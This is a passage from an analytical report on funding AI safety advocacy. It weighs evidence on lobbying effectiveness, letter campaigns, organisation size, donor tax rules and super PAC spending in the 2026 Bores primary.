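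The effect of lobbying is hard to measure because companies lobby on policies that already have some chance of passing, and they fight hardest over the ones that look likely to pass. Congress enacted none of the policies that the energy industry ignored, 8% of those with only supporters lobbying, and 14% of those with lobbyists on both sides. Given how companies choose what to lobby on, the higher rate for contested policies doesn't show that opposition helps a bill pass.

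Kang built a model in which coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy companies each decide how much to spend on lobbying over a policy, based on what it is worth to them and what the others will do. She then estimated how likely each policy would have been to pass without any lobbying. Lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by 0.054 percentage points on average, and by about 0.4 points at most.

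Lobbying rarely decided the outcome, but it was still profitable because the policies were worth so much. The average policy was worth about $802 million to the coal industry, which spent about $292,000 on each one it lobbied on. At those averages, the industry would break even if its spending raised its chance of getting the outcome it wanted by 0.036 percentage points. Kang estimated average returns of 137% to 152% after costs, or about $1.40 to $1.50 in profit for each $1 spent.

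Likewise, a tiny increase in the chance of passing an AI law that might prevent a catastrophe could justify the cost of advocating for it. But Kang's figures suggest that the earlier worked example may be far too optimistic. It assumed that a year of advocacy would raise a modest bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points. In her model, a lone supporter who spends $3 million raises a policy's chance by at most 0.05 points, a hundredth as much. The modest campaign would then lower the risk of catastrophe by at most 0.00005 points instead of 0.005.

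Extra spending also brings quickly diminishing returns in the model, where spending ten times as much on a policy doesn't quite double the effect. A large organisation could avoid some of this by spreading its money over many policies, which is harder for a group that campaigns for only one.

Spending by opponents had much more effect than spending by supporters. A lone opponent who spent $3 million could lower a policy's chance of passing by up to 1.2 percentage points, about 24 times as much as a supporter could raise it. This fits the common view that blocking a policy is easier than passing one, since an opponent needs to win at only one stage of the lawmaking process. However, Kang says the difference disappears when she uses another equation for how money affects the odds, so this is rather weak evidence.

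Her main equation also assumes that supporters' money raises a hopeless policy's chance by slightly more than a promising one's, which would matter a lot for ambitious asks. The same $3 million adds 0.05 points to a policy that starts near zero and 0.035 points to one that starts at 30%. If that were true of AI bills, the strong bill in the worked example would be about 70 times as good a use of money as the modest one. But the data don't establish this assumption, and most lobbyists would probably say that money spent on a hopeless bill does nothing.

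The study also leaves out most of what AI advocates do. It treats environmental groups as minor players and models only companies and their trade associations. It takes the list of proposed policies as given, so it can't measure the effect of getting a policy proposed or helping to write it. Encode and its co-sponsors worked with Wiener on SB 53 from early on, and that kind of work could have an effect much larger than 0.05 points.

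### Emails and calls to legislators

Experiments avoid the problem of lobbyists choosing promising bills, because researchers randomly select which legislators the lobbyists contact. Dickens reviews the main experiments in *Writing Your Representatives*.

| Experiment | Who contacted legislators | Average contact | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergan (2009), New Hampshire | Volunteers, by email | 3 messages | 20 points more support |
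| Bergan and Cole (2015), Michigan | Constituents, by phone | 22 or more calls | 12 points more support |
| Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024), two states | Professional lobbyists | One or two meetings | No significant effect |

In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, Bergan randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would receive emails supporting a bill, then compared their votes with those of legislators who received none. Three emails could matter so much there because each legislator represents only about 3,000 people and may hear from very few of them.

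In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole arranged for Michigan legislators to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls, and the effect was slightly weaker in the 65-call group than in the others. That could easily be chance, but it may mean that further calls add little once a legislator knows that constituents care. Michigan has 148 state legislators, so 12 points would amount to only 18 people even if volunteers had called every legislator. Each of these two experiments also covered only one bill.

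Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer got a very different result in *The Limits of Lobbying*. They worked with real lobbyists in four experiments across two state legislatures, and the lobbyists' visits had no significant effect on legislators' positions.

The results may differ because of who made contact. A legislator who gets a call from a constituent has reason to think a vote could affect their re-election, which a lobbyist's arguments may not give them. Lobbyists also say their influence comes from relationships built over years, which one or two meetings can't test. The experiments also measured somewhat different things. A legislator might vote for an obscure bill to please a few callers without changing their position on the policy behind it. The null results came from only three lobbyists, who may not have been typical.

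The early results may also have exaggerated the effect, as small experiments tend to do when researchers notice and publish mainly the striking results. Nobody can tell how much of the gap this explains without more experiments on constituents' messages, which would be fairly cheap to run. A group like PauseAI US could randomly choose which undecided state legislators its members write to about an audit bill, then publish how the legislators voted.

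Congressional staff say that a personal message from a constituent influences them more than a lobbyist does, and that form letters influence them least. Lobbyists told Dickens the opposite. He is unsure whom to believe. He points out that policymakers have reason to flatter whoever is asking.

### Dickens's estimate of what letters cost

Dickens used the two positive experiments to estimate the cost of changing the outcome of a vote. He assumed a smaller effect than either experiment found, then used congressional voting records to estimate how often a small shift in votes would change the result. For Congress, he scaled up by population and doubled the number of messages, because its members hear from more people and pay attention to more campaigns.

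| | Messages to change one outcome (median) | Cost (median) | 90% range for cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan legislature | 17,000 | $440,000 | $31,000 to $3.8 million |
| California legislature | | $3.1 million | $220,000 to $27 million |
| US Congress | 2.2 million | $58 million | $4 million to $500 million |

These are expected values for campaigns of ordinary size. In the model, 19,000 messages give a campaign a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress. Sending 2.2 million messages would not guarantee a changed vote.

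The cost depends heavily on how Dickens values volunteers' time. His median estimates come to about $26 a message, assuming that volunteers earn more than average and write each letter themselves. Form letters take about a tenth of the time, so they would cut the cost to around $2.60 each if they worked equally well. He expects them to work less well, although the New Hampshire emails that produced the largest effect were probably form letters. The estimate for Congress is the least certain, because nobody has run either experiment there and the adjustment for its busier inboxes is a guess.

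Dickens thinks he would pay $58 million for a federal version of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and that $3.1 million for a Californian bill sounds like a great deal. His model assumes that the obstacle is the legislature's vote. For SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, the obstacle was the governor, so letters to Newsom or Hochul might have helped more than letters to state senators. In Congress, most bills never reach a vote. More than 70% of the energy policies Kang studied never reached the floor of either chamber. A letter campaign there may do more good by persuading a committee chair to hold a vote than by winning over other members.

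Letter campaigns are still attractive for small organisations. PauseAI US can run one with very few paid staff, and volunteers' time doesn't come out of its budget. If the Michigan result holds, letters from a few dozen constituents in each district would have more effect than thousands of letters to one office. That would favour a group with members spread across a state over one with many members in San Francisco.

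### The climate bill that large organisations lost

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, or Waxman-Markey bill, is a well-known case of large organisations backing a negotiated compromise and losing. In 2007, several of the biggest environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, formed the US Climate Action Partnership with companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy. They agreed on a cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to pollute. The bill followed much of their plan and would have given away most of the early permits to win over industry. The House passed it in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

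In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the environmental groups' strategy. She argued that they had put their effort into bargaining with companies in Washington, expecting this to bring Republican votes. Meanwhile, Republican activists and voters had turned against climate action, and the Tea Party made it dangerous for Republican politicians to cooperate. The groups had no network across the states to push back. Skocpol compared them with the campaign for health reform, which also made deals with industry but had unions and community groups organising around the country. She suggested returning the money from carbon permits to citizens, so that they would have a reason to defend the policy.

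The climate writer Joseph Romm replied that Skocpol was too easy on President Obama, who put health reform first and did little to press the Senate on climate. Other explanations include the recession and the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, when several Democratic senators came from coal states. The results from the 98 issues give Romm some support, since presidents made more difference than anything lobbyists controlled. The comparison with health reform is also weaker evidence than it seems, because health reform passed the Senate with exactly 60 votes and no Republicans, so it didn't need to overcome the Republican opposition that Skocpol describes. It needed every Democrat, and a grassroots network might not have persuaded coal-state senators to vote for a climate bill.

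Meng and Rode (2019) estimated how much corporate lobbying changed the chance that a US cap-and-trade bill would pass. They took the odds from a prediction market, where people bet on whether the United States would adopt the policy. If a company's shares fell on days when the odds rose, investors evidently expected the company to lose from the bill. The researchers compared these expected gains and losses with each company's lobbying spending. According to emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, they concluded that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* gives the change as a fall from 55% to 42%.

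So lobbying did a lot of damage but probably didn't decide the outcome. On these figures, the bill had a 45% chance of failing without lobbying and a 58% chance with it. Since it failed, the probability that lobbying made the difference is about 13 in 58, or 22%.

The 13-point effect is more than 30 times the largest effect Kang found for any energy policy. Part of the gap must come from the bill, which affected most of the economy and drew far more lobbying than a typical tax credit. The rest may come from the models, since neither study had data on what would have happened without lobbying. Both studies found that lobbying is profitable, and Rode describes an earlier version of the climate study that estimated companies' average returns at more than 400%. Both also found diminishing returns and an advantage for opponents, though Kang's finding on opponents depends on her choice of equation.

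Waxman-Markey therefore shows that a moderate bill with large backers can fail, but it is much weaker evidence that an ambitious bill would have done better. Skocpol's alternative was designed to be more popular, and a stricter cap would presumably have cost votes in coal states. Meng and Rode recommend something closer to the original strategy but better targeted, because giving free permits to the right companies could have weakened the opposition. SB 53's revenue threshold similarly gives start-ups less reason to fight the law.

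### How far this applies to AI

Almost all these studies cover issues that most voters never hear of, and AI is no longer such an issue. Among the 98 issues, those that attracted more attention were no more likely to end in change. But the seven that attracted the most followed an unusual pattern, with four ending in significant change, three in no change, and none in modest change. Seven cases are too few to settle much, and three of the four that ended in significant change were major presidential initiatives. Still, they give some reason to doubt that a modest bill remains the safer choice once an issue dominates the news.

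Attention to an issue also changes what lobbying money can achieve. A senator whose office already receives thousands of emails about AI and data centres won't be surprised by three more, so the state experiments probably overstate what letters would achieve in Congress now. They may still be a fair guide to how a state legislator who has never received a letter about audits would respond. A lawmaker who has just seen AI agents break into a company needs less persuading that there is a problem and more help deciding what to do about it, so experts who can draft a workable bill quickly become more valuable.

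AI companies can also outspend safety groups many times over. If they behave like the industries in these studies, they will spend most when a bill looks likely to pass, and a campaign that succeeds early will face more opposition later. However, they don't always take the same side. Businesses were on both sides of most of the 98 issues, as they were on Illinois's audit law. In the 16 cases where business alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, business won nine and lost seven. Safety groups don't need to match the industry's budget to have a chance, especially if they can find allies among the companies.

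The president is a bigger obstacle in Washington. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that changes the administration opposed had a 6% chance of success. A federal bill that President Trump dislikes probably has no better chance, however much advocates spend. Kang's study covers Congress too, and none of the research measures lobbying of governors, who decided what became law in California and New York.

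Advocates who try to protect state AI laws from preemption are defending existing policy, which all three lobbying studies suggest is easier than changing it. The defeat of the 2025 moratorium fits this pattern. But in the 98 issues, moving from poor to rich relative to opponents added a similar amount to each side's chances, 18 points for defenders and 15 for challengers. So if a threat to state laws would probably fail anyway, an extra dollar may do as much good supporting a new law, even one that is likely to lose.

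## Whether the next dollar does more in a large or a small organisation

Safety groups can't match the industry's spending, so their donors need to know where an extra dollar does the most good. A writer appealing to those donors in 2026 pointed out that eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the biggest safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000.

The second figure is for the CAIS Action Fund, which probably wasn't the biggest spender on lobbying. According to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax returns, ARI paid outside lobbying firms $467,500 in 2024. That October, ARI reported $230,000 in expenses in its quarterly lobbying disclosure to the U.S. Senate (2024), a rate of $920,000 a year. From that rate, ARI could have cut its lobbying by 65% in 2025 and still spent more than the Action Fund. A cut that deep seems unlikely in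 a year when Congress twice considered overriding state AI laws, which ARI wants to protect.

| Organisation | Year | Size or spending |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | 2024 | 8 employees; raised $5.2 million and spent $2.6 million |
| Center for AI Policy (CAIP) | 2025 | 10 staff; needed $1.6 million a year |
| CAIS Action Fund | 2025 | $310,000 on lobbying |
| PauseAI US | 2025 | One full-time lobbyist |
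| Public First | 2026 | $20 million from Anthropic |
| Future of Life Institute | 2024 | Endowment of about $400 million |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $2.99 million on lobbying |
| Nvidia | 2025 | $4.95 million on lobbying |
| Meta | 2024 | $24 million on lobbying |

The industry's $105 million is also a loose measure, because it covers everything those companies lobbied on. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* reports that they represented 774 organisations.

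Many of those lobbyists worked for healthcare, media or manufacturing companies that may have no view on frontier safety. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* reports that software and services companies employed 30% of the lobbyists, which is still about 1,050 people. In early 2024, CAIP and the CAIS Action Fund had ten registered lobbyists between them.

### What a larger budget buys

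ARI paid Douglass Calidas, its head of government affairs, $463,000 in 2024, one and a half times what the CAIS Action Fund spent on all its lobbying in 2025. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION* lists Calidas as a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and counsel to Senator Joe Manchin. It also lists Patrick Hayes, who was one of ARI's outside lobbyists, as a former chief of staff to Manchin. Another outside firm has registered with the Clerk of the House of Representatives to lobby for ARI.

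Klobuchar is a Democrat, and Manchin was one for most of his career. A group that wants Republican votes also needs people who have worked for Republicans, but a small group can hire them. CAIP's lobbyists included a former legislative director for a Republican congressman and a former adviser to a Democratic congresswoman. A bigger budget mostly lets a group hire more of these people, and more senior ones.

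The number of lobbyists matters because Congress is large. CAIP had two lobbyists for 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees. It held 406 meetings in nearly two years, or about 53 a quarter. That is enough to keep up with the offices most interested in AI, but it reaches only a tenth of members each quarter.

More money can also pay for new methods. ARI spent $6,197 on advertising in 2024, and two years later it could afford a campaign against Trahan in her district.

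An organisation's size is a weaker guarantee that it will last than it seems. At the end of 2024, ARI had about $265,000 in cash and savings, enough for five weeks at that year's average spending. When CAIP appealed for help in May 2025, it had $150,000, which would also have lasted about five weeks. But donors had promised ARI another $3.1 million, while CAIP had no guaranteed income.

### What a larger budget costs

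ARI depended heavily on one donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy's $3 million grant would be 57% of what ARI raised in 2024 if ARI counted the whole grant that year. Impala, a database of nonprofits, lists $16.8 million in gifts to ARI from Open Philanthropy's Action Fund. That is nearly three times the total ARI reported raising in 2023 and 2024, so either most of it came later or the figure is wrong.

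A group that gets most of its income from one funder has reason to avoid embarrassing that funder, and it can lose that income if the funder changes its mind. By early 2025, Open Philanthropy had reportedly stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks.

Allies also limit what a large group can do. Leicht thinks the coalition that defeated the 2025 moratorium is very good at stopping bills but hard to turn towards making deals. Even if ARI's leaders decided that a federal bargain was worth having, they might hesitate, because they would be abandoning unions and child safety groups whose help they may need later.

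It is harder to show that large groups are more cautious in what they say. Dickens reviewed 28 organisations in 2024 and complained that several well-funded ones published policy reports nobody could disagree with, offering advice such as giving regulators enough expertise. He found CAIP's one-page summary of its bill clearer and more concrete. But this is one reader's impression, and he spent only an hour or two on each group and already favoured a pause. Groups that publish vague reports may also do their useful work in private.

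### What a small group can add

Small groups can do most when nobody else is doing the work. In 2024, members of Congress introduced the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop identity checks on people who order synthetic DNA. This matters for AI because a terrorist could use a model to design a dangerous sequence and then order it by post. CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing the bill. Endorsing a bill costs very little, but a sponsor who gets no endorsements might reasonably conclude that experts don't care.

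PauseAI US has more than 15 local groups whose members write to and visit their representatives. Larger organisations could organise letters too, but few have volunteers willing to write them. PauseAI US's work is therefore hard to replace, although the evidence that letters influence Congress is weak.

A small group can also ask for one thing and change its approach quickly. An organisation with a large board and fifty coalition partners would probably have taken longer than ControlAI did to switch to cold emailing.

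Working on a bill or tactic that other groups have left alone isn't always valuable, because sometimes they left it after trying it and failing. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act didn't pass, and one more endorsement might not have changed that.

### How fast the returns fall

Each extra dollar usually does less than the one before, because a group does its most useful work first. A common way to model this is to assume that an organisation's value grows with the logarithm of its budget:

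*Value = k × ln(budget)*

Here *k* measures how good the group is at turning money into results. Every doubling of the budget then adds the same amount of value, whether from $0.5 million to $1 million or from $10 million to $20 million. The value of one more dollar is *k* divided by the budget. If two groups have the same *k*, an extra dollar does 20 times as much for a group with a $0.5 million budget as for one with a $10 million budget.

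The small group's advantage is smaller for a large gift, because each additional dollar it spends does less than the one before. A gift of $1 million would do about 11.5 times as much at the small group as at the large one.

The result depends heavily on the logarithm, which nobody has tested on AI advocacy. Other curves give very different answers:

| How value grows | A dollar at $0.5 million compared with $10 million |
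|---|---|
| Each doubling of the budget adds the same amount | 20 times as much |
| Ten times the budget doubles the value | 8 times as much |
| Four times the budget doubles the value | 4.5 times as much |
| Twice the budget doubles the value | The same |
| Twice the budget multiplies the value by 2.3 | About half as much |

The second row is close to what Kang's model implies for spending on a single energy policy. The last row describes a group that becomes more effective per dollar as it grows, perhaps because it can cover every committee or afford a lawyer who drafts bills. That is plausible when a group grows from two staff to ten, but less so when it grows from fifty to a hundred.

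A minimum workable size can reverse the result. Suppose a group needs at least three employees to achieve anything. At CAIP's cost of about $160,000 per employee, that would require $480,000. If the group has $300,000, an extra dollar does no good unless other donors supply the remaining $180,000, and it would do more at the $10 million group. A group just above the minimum gets the most from an extra dollar but would collapse if its income fell by 5%.

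Someone who gives to the small group must therefore believe that it can survive, or that the gift will help it survive, and that it isn't much worse at its work than the large group. On the logarithmic curve, the next dollar does more in the large group only if that group's *k* is more than 20 times the small group's. The small group can still fail this test, because a badly run group can have a *k* of zero or below.

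Someone who gives to the large group must believe that its returns fall slowly as its budget grows, or that it is far better run. They also need to check that it will spend the money, because a gift to an organisation with a $400 million endowment may only enlarge the endowment. And if a major funder has promised to cover whatever a group can't raise elsewhere, the gift only saves that funder money.

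The gaps between real groups can be much smaller than in this example. ARI spent $2.6 million in 2024, and CAIP needed $1.6 million in 2025. On the logarithmic curve, a dollar would do about 1.6 times as much at CAIP. Being somewhat better run would be enough for ARI to cancel that out, so a donor choosing between them would have learned more from their track records than from their budgets.

### The Center for AI Policy

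CAIP launched in June 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, and closed in 2025. Its model bill, first published in April 2024, would have required independent audits of the most advanced models. The bill came close to licensing, because a new federal office could have blocked a model's release if it wasn't satisfied with the audit.

The bill would also have given the government emergency powers over an AI system that was escaping human control. People who together suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could have sued. Wholesalers that sold 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter would have had to report the sales, so that officials would know who was building large data centres.

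Jason Green-Lowe, the lawyer who ran CAIP, chose not to ask for a pause. In his experience, congressional staff met that idea with "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting, whereas proposing audits got him invited back. By spring 2025, three congressional offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills became law. Green-Lowe accepted that Congress might do nothing for years, but he wanted a finished bill and friendly contacts ready when an AI disaster made it act.

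CAIP raised money easily at first. In 2024, several donors wrote six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom. Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding a new employee and only about one hour raising that person's salary. He expanded the staff to ten by January 2025. Then CAIP's income fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, MIRI and several other funders declined to fund it, and Green-Lowe asked the public for help when it had about a month's money left.

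Green-Lowe denied that he had overspent, saying the team's size had looked modest given the money available in 2024. He said no funder had given him a specific criticism, though some had heard from others that CAIP wasn't a good investment. He blamed a bias towards research. By his count, AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and grantmakers employed four times as many former academics as people with advocacy experience. But he also said that four volunteers with no political experience had founded CAIP, that most of them left soon after the first professionals arrived, and that he had never formally led an organisation before.

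A former research fellow at CAIP was more critical, writing that the group had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. He had first blamed funders, but people who knew them convinced him that CAIP's own failings mattered more than he had thought. None of these people told him that CAIP had done more harm than good.

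One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal warned about adverse selection. If every major funder has rejected a group, the remaining donors are likely to be those who know least about it, and funders seldom publish their reasons. The reader also doubted that politics had scared everyone off, because some private donors tolerate a lot of risk. A collaborator replied that CAIP was among the best groups of its kind in Washington.

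Dickens gave $10,000, which would have kept CAIP open for a little over two days. Another reader saw this problem and wanted a "compact" in which nobody would pay unless enough people joined. The crowdfunding site Manifund offered something similar, with a minimum of $50,000. That is a sensible way to fund a group below its minimum size, but $50,000 would have kept CAIP open for only eleven more days.

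Funders' dislike of ambitious asks can't fully explain CAIP's closure. ControlAI asks for much more than CAIP did, and by 2026 it was well enough funded to accept only gifts of $100,000 or more. It may have found different donors, or donors may have trusted its management more. But not every ambitious group found it easy to raise money, as PauseAI US was still looking for funding after CAIP closed.

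CAIP might also have survived by shrinking. Green-Lowe argued that two lobbyists needed a policy expert, a technical expert, organisers and a communications director behind them, because congressional offices asked whom CAIP represented and lost interest if nobody could say. Yet CAIP had managed with five or fewer employees for most of its first year, and ControlAI's British campaign had about three people. At CAIP's 2025 costs, employing five people would have required about $800,000.

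The crisis that Green-Lowe was waiting for arguably came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Keeping CAIP open for the 14 months until then would have cost about $1.9 million. The FRONTIER Act, introduced that month, includes audits and an emergency power that resemble parts of CAIP's bill. CAIP's lobbyists could have helped strengthen the act and find sponsors. But Congress arrived at these ideas a year after CAIP closed, so CAIP may not have been as necessary as its staff believed.

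### How funders' preferences distort the comparison

Comparing what large and small groups have achieved may not show whether size helps. Funders decide which groups become large, and if they prefer moderate asks, the large groups will mostly be moderate. Their successes may then be due more to what they asked for than to how much they spent.

Suppose there are ten moderate groups and ten ambitious ones. Whatever their budgets, each moderate group has a 50% chance of getting its bill passed and each ambitious one has a 10% chance. Funders make eight of the moderate groups large, but only two of the ambitious ones.

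| | Moderate groups | Ambitious groups | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 8 | 2 | 42% |
| Small | 2 | 8 | 18% |

The large groups appear more than twice as successful, although money made no difference. The comparison also leaves out how much each bill would reduce risk, and including that might favour the ambitious groups.

Other biases distort the comparison in both directions. A group that wins attracts donations, so a large budget can be a result of success. A list of today's small organisations leaves out groups like CAIP that have closed, which makes small organisations look more successful. And if funders are good judges of management, large groups may have better records because they are better run, which an extra dollar wouldn't change.

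Funders could produce much better evidence themselves by comparing, two years later, the applicants they narrowly reject each year with those they narrowly decide to fund. The samples would be small, but the two groups would start out alike, so the comparison would show what the money did.

Funders seem to prefer research to lobbying. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research and nearly $40 million to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Each grant was at least 12 times as large as ARI's. CAIP's former research fellow estimated that direct advocacy gets between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding. Someone who knew the field's funding gave him a best guess of 2.5%, or about $20 million a year. The fellow's own estimate started from public grants, so it may miss political grants that funders prefer not to publish.

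Part of the reason is legal. Private foundations must follow extra rules when they give to a 501(c)(4), and many donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose holders recommend grants) and employers' matching schemes can't give to one. Charities that pass on donations, such as Manifund, can send only limited sums to lobbying groups.

Tax also matters to individual donors. Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity in 2026. Only the part of the gift above 0.5% of their income is deductible, so they get no federal deduction on the first $25,000 and save 35% of the rest in tax. The gift costs them $658,750. If they gave that amount to a 501(c)(4) instead, it would have to do about 1.5 times as much good with each dollar to match the charity. The difference can disappear for small gifts. Someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000, which is 0.5% of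 their income, gets no federal deduction for either kind of organisation.

These rules make individual donors more important to lobbying groups than to research groups. A foundation may be unable to replace those donors' gifts, even if it likes the work.

### Many organisations or one strategy?

Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich as those companies go public, and many of them care about safety, so more money may be coming. He thinks the existing groups couldn't spend it all well. Only a few have the political experience to handle large sums, and most of those have bet on the same strategy of pursuing state laws and a broad alliance. New donors would have to fund that strategy too or not give.

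He would like many separate organisations with different politics, partly because the donors disagree with each other. Some want the most powerful models kept inside companies, while others think gradual public release is the only safe way to develop them. Politicians also differ in whom they will listen to. A Republican outside the party's mainstream may avoid a donor with Democratic roots, and a left-wing populist won't want help from a group with ties to AI companies.

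A portfolio of groups with different strategies is more likely to include one that is right. If each strategy has a 30% chance of being right, three groups with unrelated strategies have a 66% chance that at least one is right, while ten groups that share a strategy still have a 30% chance. Splitting the budget loses little if returns fall quickly as a group's budget grows, provided that each group stays above its minimum size.

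Leicht describes the opposing case, which is that safety advocates need to act together to win anything. On this view, Democrats will lead on regulating technology, and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child safety groups and public opinion, so donors should choose the best available strategy and put everything into it. Leicht replies that this overrates what more money can do, because once a group has persuaded a presidential candidate and a few lawmakers to care, further spending mostly goes into trying to win elections, which is much harder.

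November's election results support both sides of the argument. Democrats won the House and the Senate, which favours the single-strategy case. But with 56 Senate seats they still need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and those Republicans may want to hear about AI safety from someone who shares their politics.

Many organisations can also block one another. Suppose a bill's sponsors will drop it if any prominent safety group objects, and each group has a 20% chance of objecting. The bill has an 80% chance of avoiding an objection if there is one group, but only a 33% chance if there are five that decide independently. Leicht accepts that there would be more open conflict and says he prefers it to agreement on weakly held beliefs. That seems reasonable while advocates are working out what to ask for, but much less so in the week of a vote.

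Green-Lowe said congressional offices often asked him what other groups thought of his bill, because they wanted to know whether it could pass. Support from a union, a technology company and a conservative family group would answer that question, but support from five AI safety groups with the same funder would be little better evidence of broad support than an endorsement from one. A single large organisation with varied allies could therefore appear to have broader support than a dozen small ones, though it would owe those allies something in return.

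Some funders worry that extra groups use up lawmakers' attention. Green-Lowe estimated in 2025 that the average congressional staffer could spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. If so, one bad meeting could take up the time a better group needed. But meetings can also create interest. Congressman Bill Foster came to CAIP's demonstration of AI risks and later went to other AI safety events. By late 2026 staffers had far more reason to make time for AI, so this worry has weakened.

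Leicht's plan may be limited more by people than by money. He says new groups need senior staff with good reputations in Washington, and that such people won't let funders dictate their tactics. The groups also need time to test messages and earn trust, so donors who want one ready for the 2028 primaries have to start it well beforehand. CAIP's former fellow counted more than ten programmes that train AI safety researchers and none that trains people to go directly into advocacy. But in Britain, someone with five or six years' lobbying experience reported finding only one or two AI safety jobs to apply for in most of a year, so at least part of the problem may be that too few organisations have the money to hire.

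## What happens when opponents match the money

Opponents notice a large organisation more easily than a small one. They can name it in their fundraising appeals and raise enough to offset its spending, a response that political scientists call counter-mobilisation. The 2026 US elections are a good place to look for this response because two networks of super PACs with opposite aims competed over some of the same seats and had to report most of their spending.

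Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Public First, which wants stricter rules, launched months later to counter it. Public First's leaders are Brad Carson, who is also ARI's president, and the Republican Chris Stewart. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

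Each side seems to have organised partly in response to the other. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks investors created Leading the Future because Anthropic was supporting state AI laws (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher, gave $500,000 to Public First's side and said in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending.

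### How matched spending cancels out

Economists often model a contest like this with a simple formula:

*Chance of winning = own spending ÷ (own spending + opponent's spending)*

| Spending for a candidate | Spending against | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $2 million | $1 million | 67% |
| $2 million | $2 million | 50% |
| $15 million | $8 million | 65% |
| $30 million | $16 million | 65% |
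| $25 million | $18 million | 58% |

If both sides double their spending, only the cost changes. If both add the same amount, as in the last row, the side that was ahead loses some of its lead. When the larger side spends $15 million and the smaller side $8 million, the smaller side needs only about $530,000 to cancel each extra $1 million from the larger.

Suppose a seat is worth $40 million to each side. If both are spending $1 million, either can spend another million to raise its chance of winning by 17 percentage points, which is worth about $6.7 million. The other side has the same reason to respond, so both keep spending more until each reaches $10 million. Each then has the same 50% chance of winning that it had at $1 million.

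Even in the model, opponents don't always match spending. If one side went on to spend $20 million, the other would do best to cut back to about $8.3 million, since further spending would cost more than it gained. An overwhelming budget can therefore deter opponents. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, tried this in 2024, spending more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown and so warning other politicians not to oppose the industry. Brown lost that year but won a Senate seat again in 2026. The model also assumes that opponents care about the seat as much as before, but a huge hostile campaign may make them care more.

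### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Public First spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future about $8 million against him. The formula gives him a 65% chance of winning. He lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, 39% to 35%.

The formula leaves out money from other donors. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind Lasher. Adding this to Leading the Future's $8 million cuts Bores's chance to 45%. Other pro-safety super PACs also backed Bores, and counting the $19 million that Transformer reports for all of them brings his chance back up to 51%.

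The formula also assumes that the candidates started level, but Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, Bores had a 10% chance of winning on the betting market Kalshi, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by the ratio of spending, $19 million to $18 million, raises his chance only to 10.5%.

Kalshi still gave Bores a 31% chance of winning the day before the vote. Transformer points out that the attacks made the race a national story and brought him plenty of favourable coverage, so Leading the Future may have helped the candidate it wanted to beat. Bores may also have campaigned well.

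Polls suggest that the late money achieved little. Bores was nine points behind in April, but by May every poll put the gap at four points or less, and some had him ahead. Public First's Democratic arm had spent only $3.9 million on him by 10 June, according to Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed that day. Nearly three-quarters of its $15 million came in roughly the last two weeks, and the final gap was four points. Leading the Future's late spending may have cancelled its effect, or perhaps few voters were still persuadable.

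One defeat can't establish how much money matters in general. Bores had a 35% chance of losing if the formula is right, and a 90% chance if the money did nothing and his chance of winning stayed at 10%. His loss favours the second explanation by about 2.6 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give the formula a 28% chance of being right, which is a real drop but far from a refutation. The race shows that outspending the industry by nearly two to one doesn't guarantee a seat.

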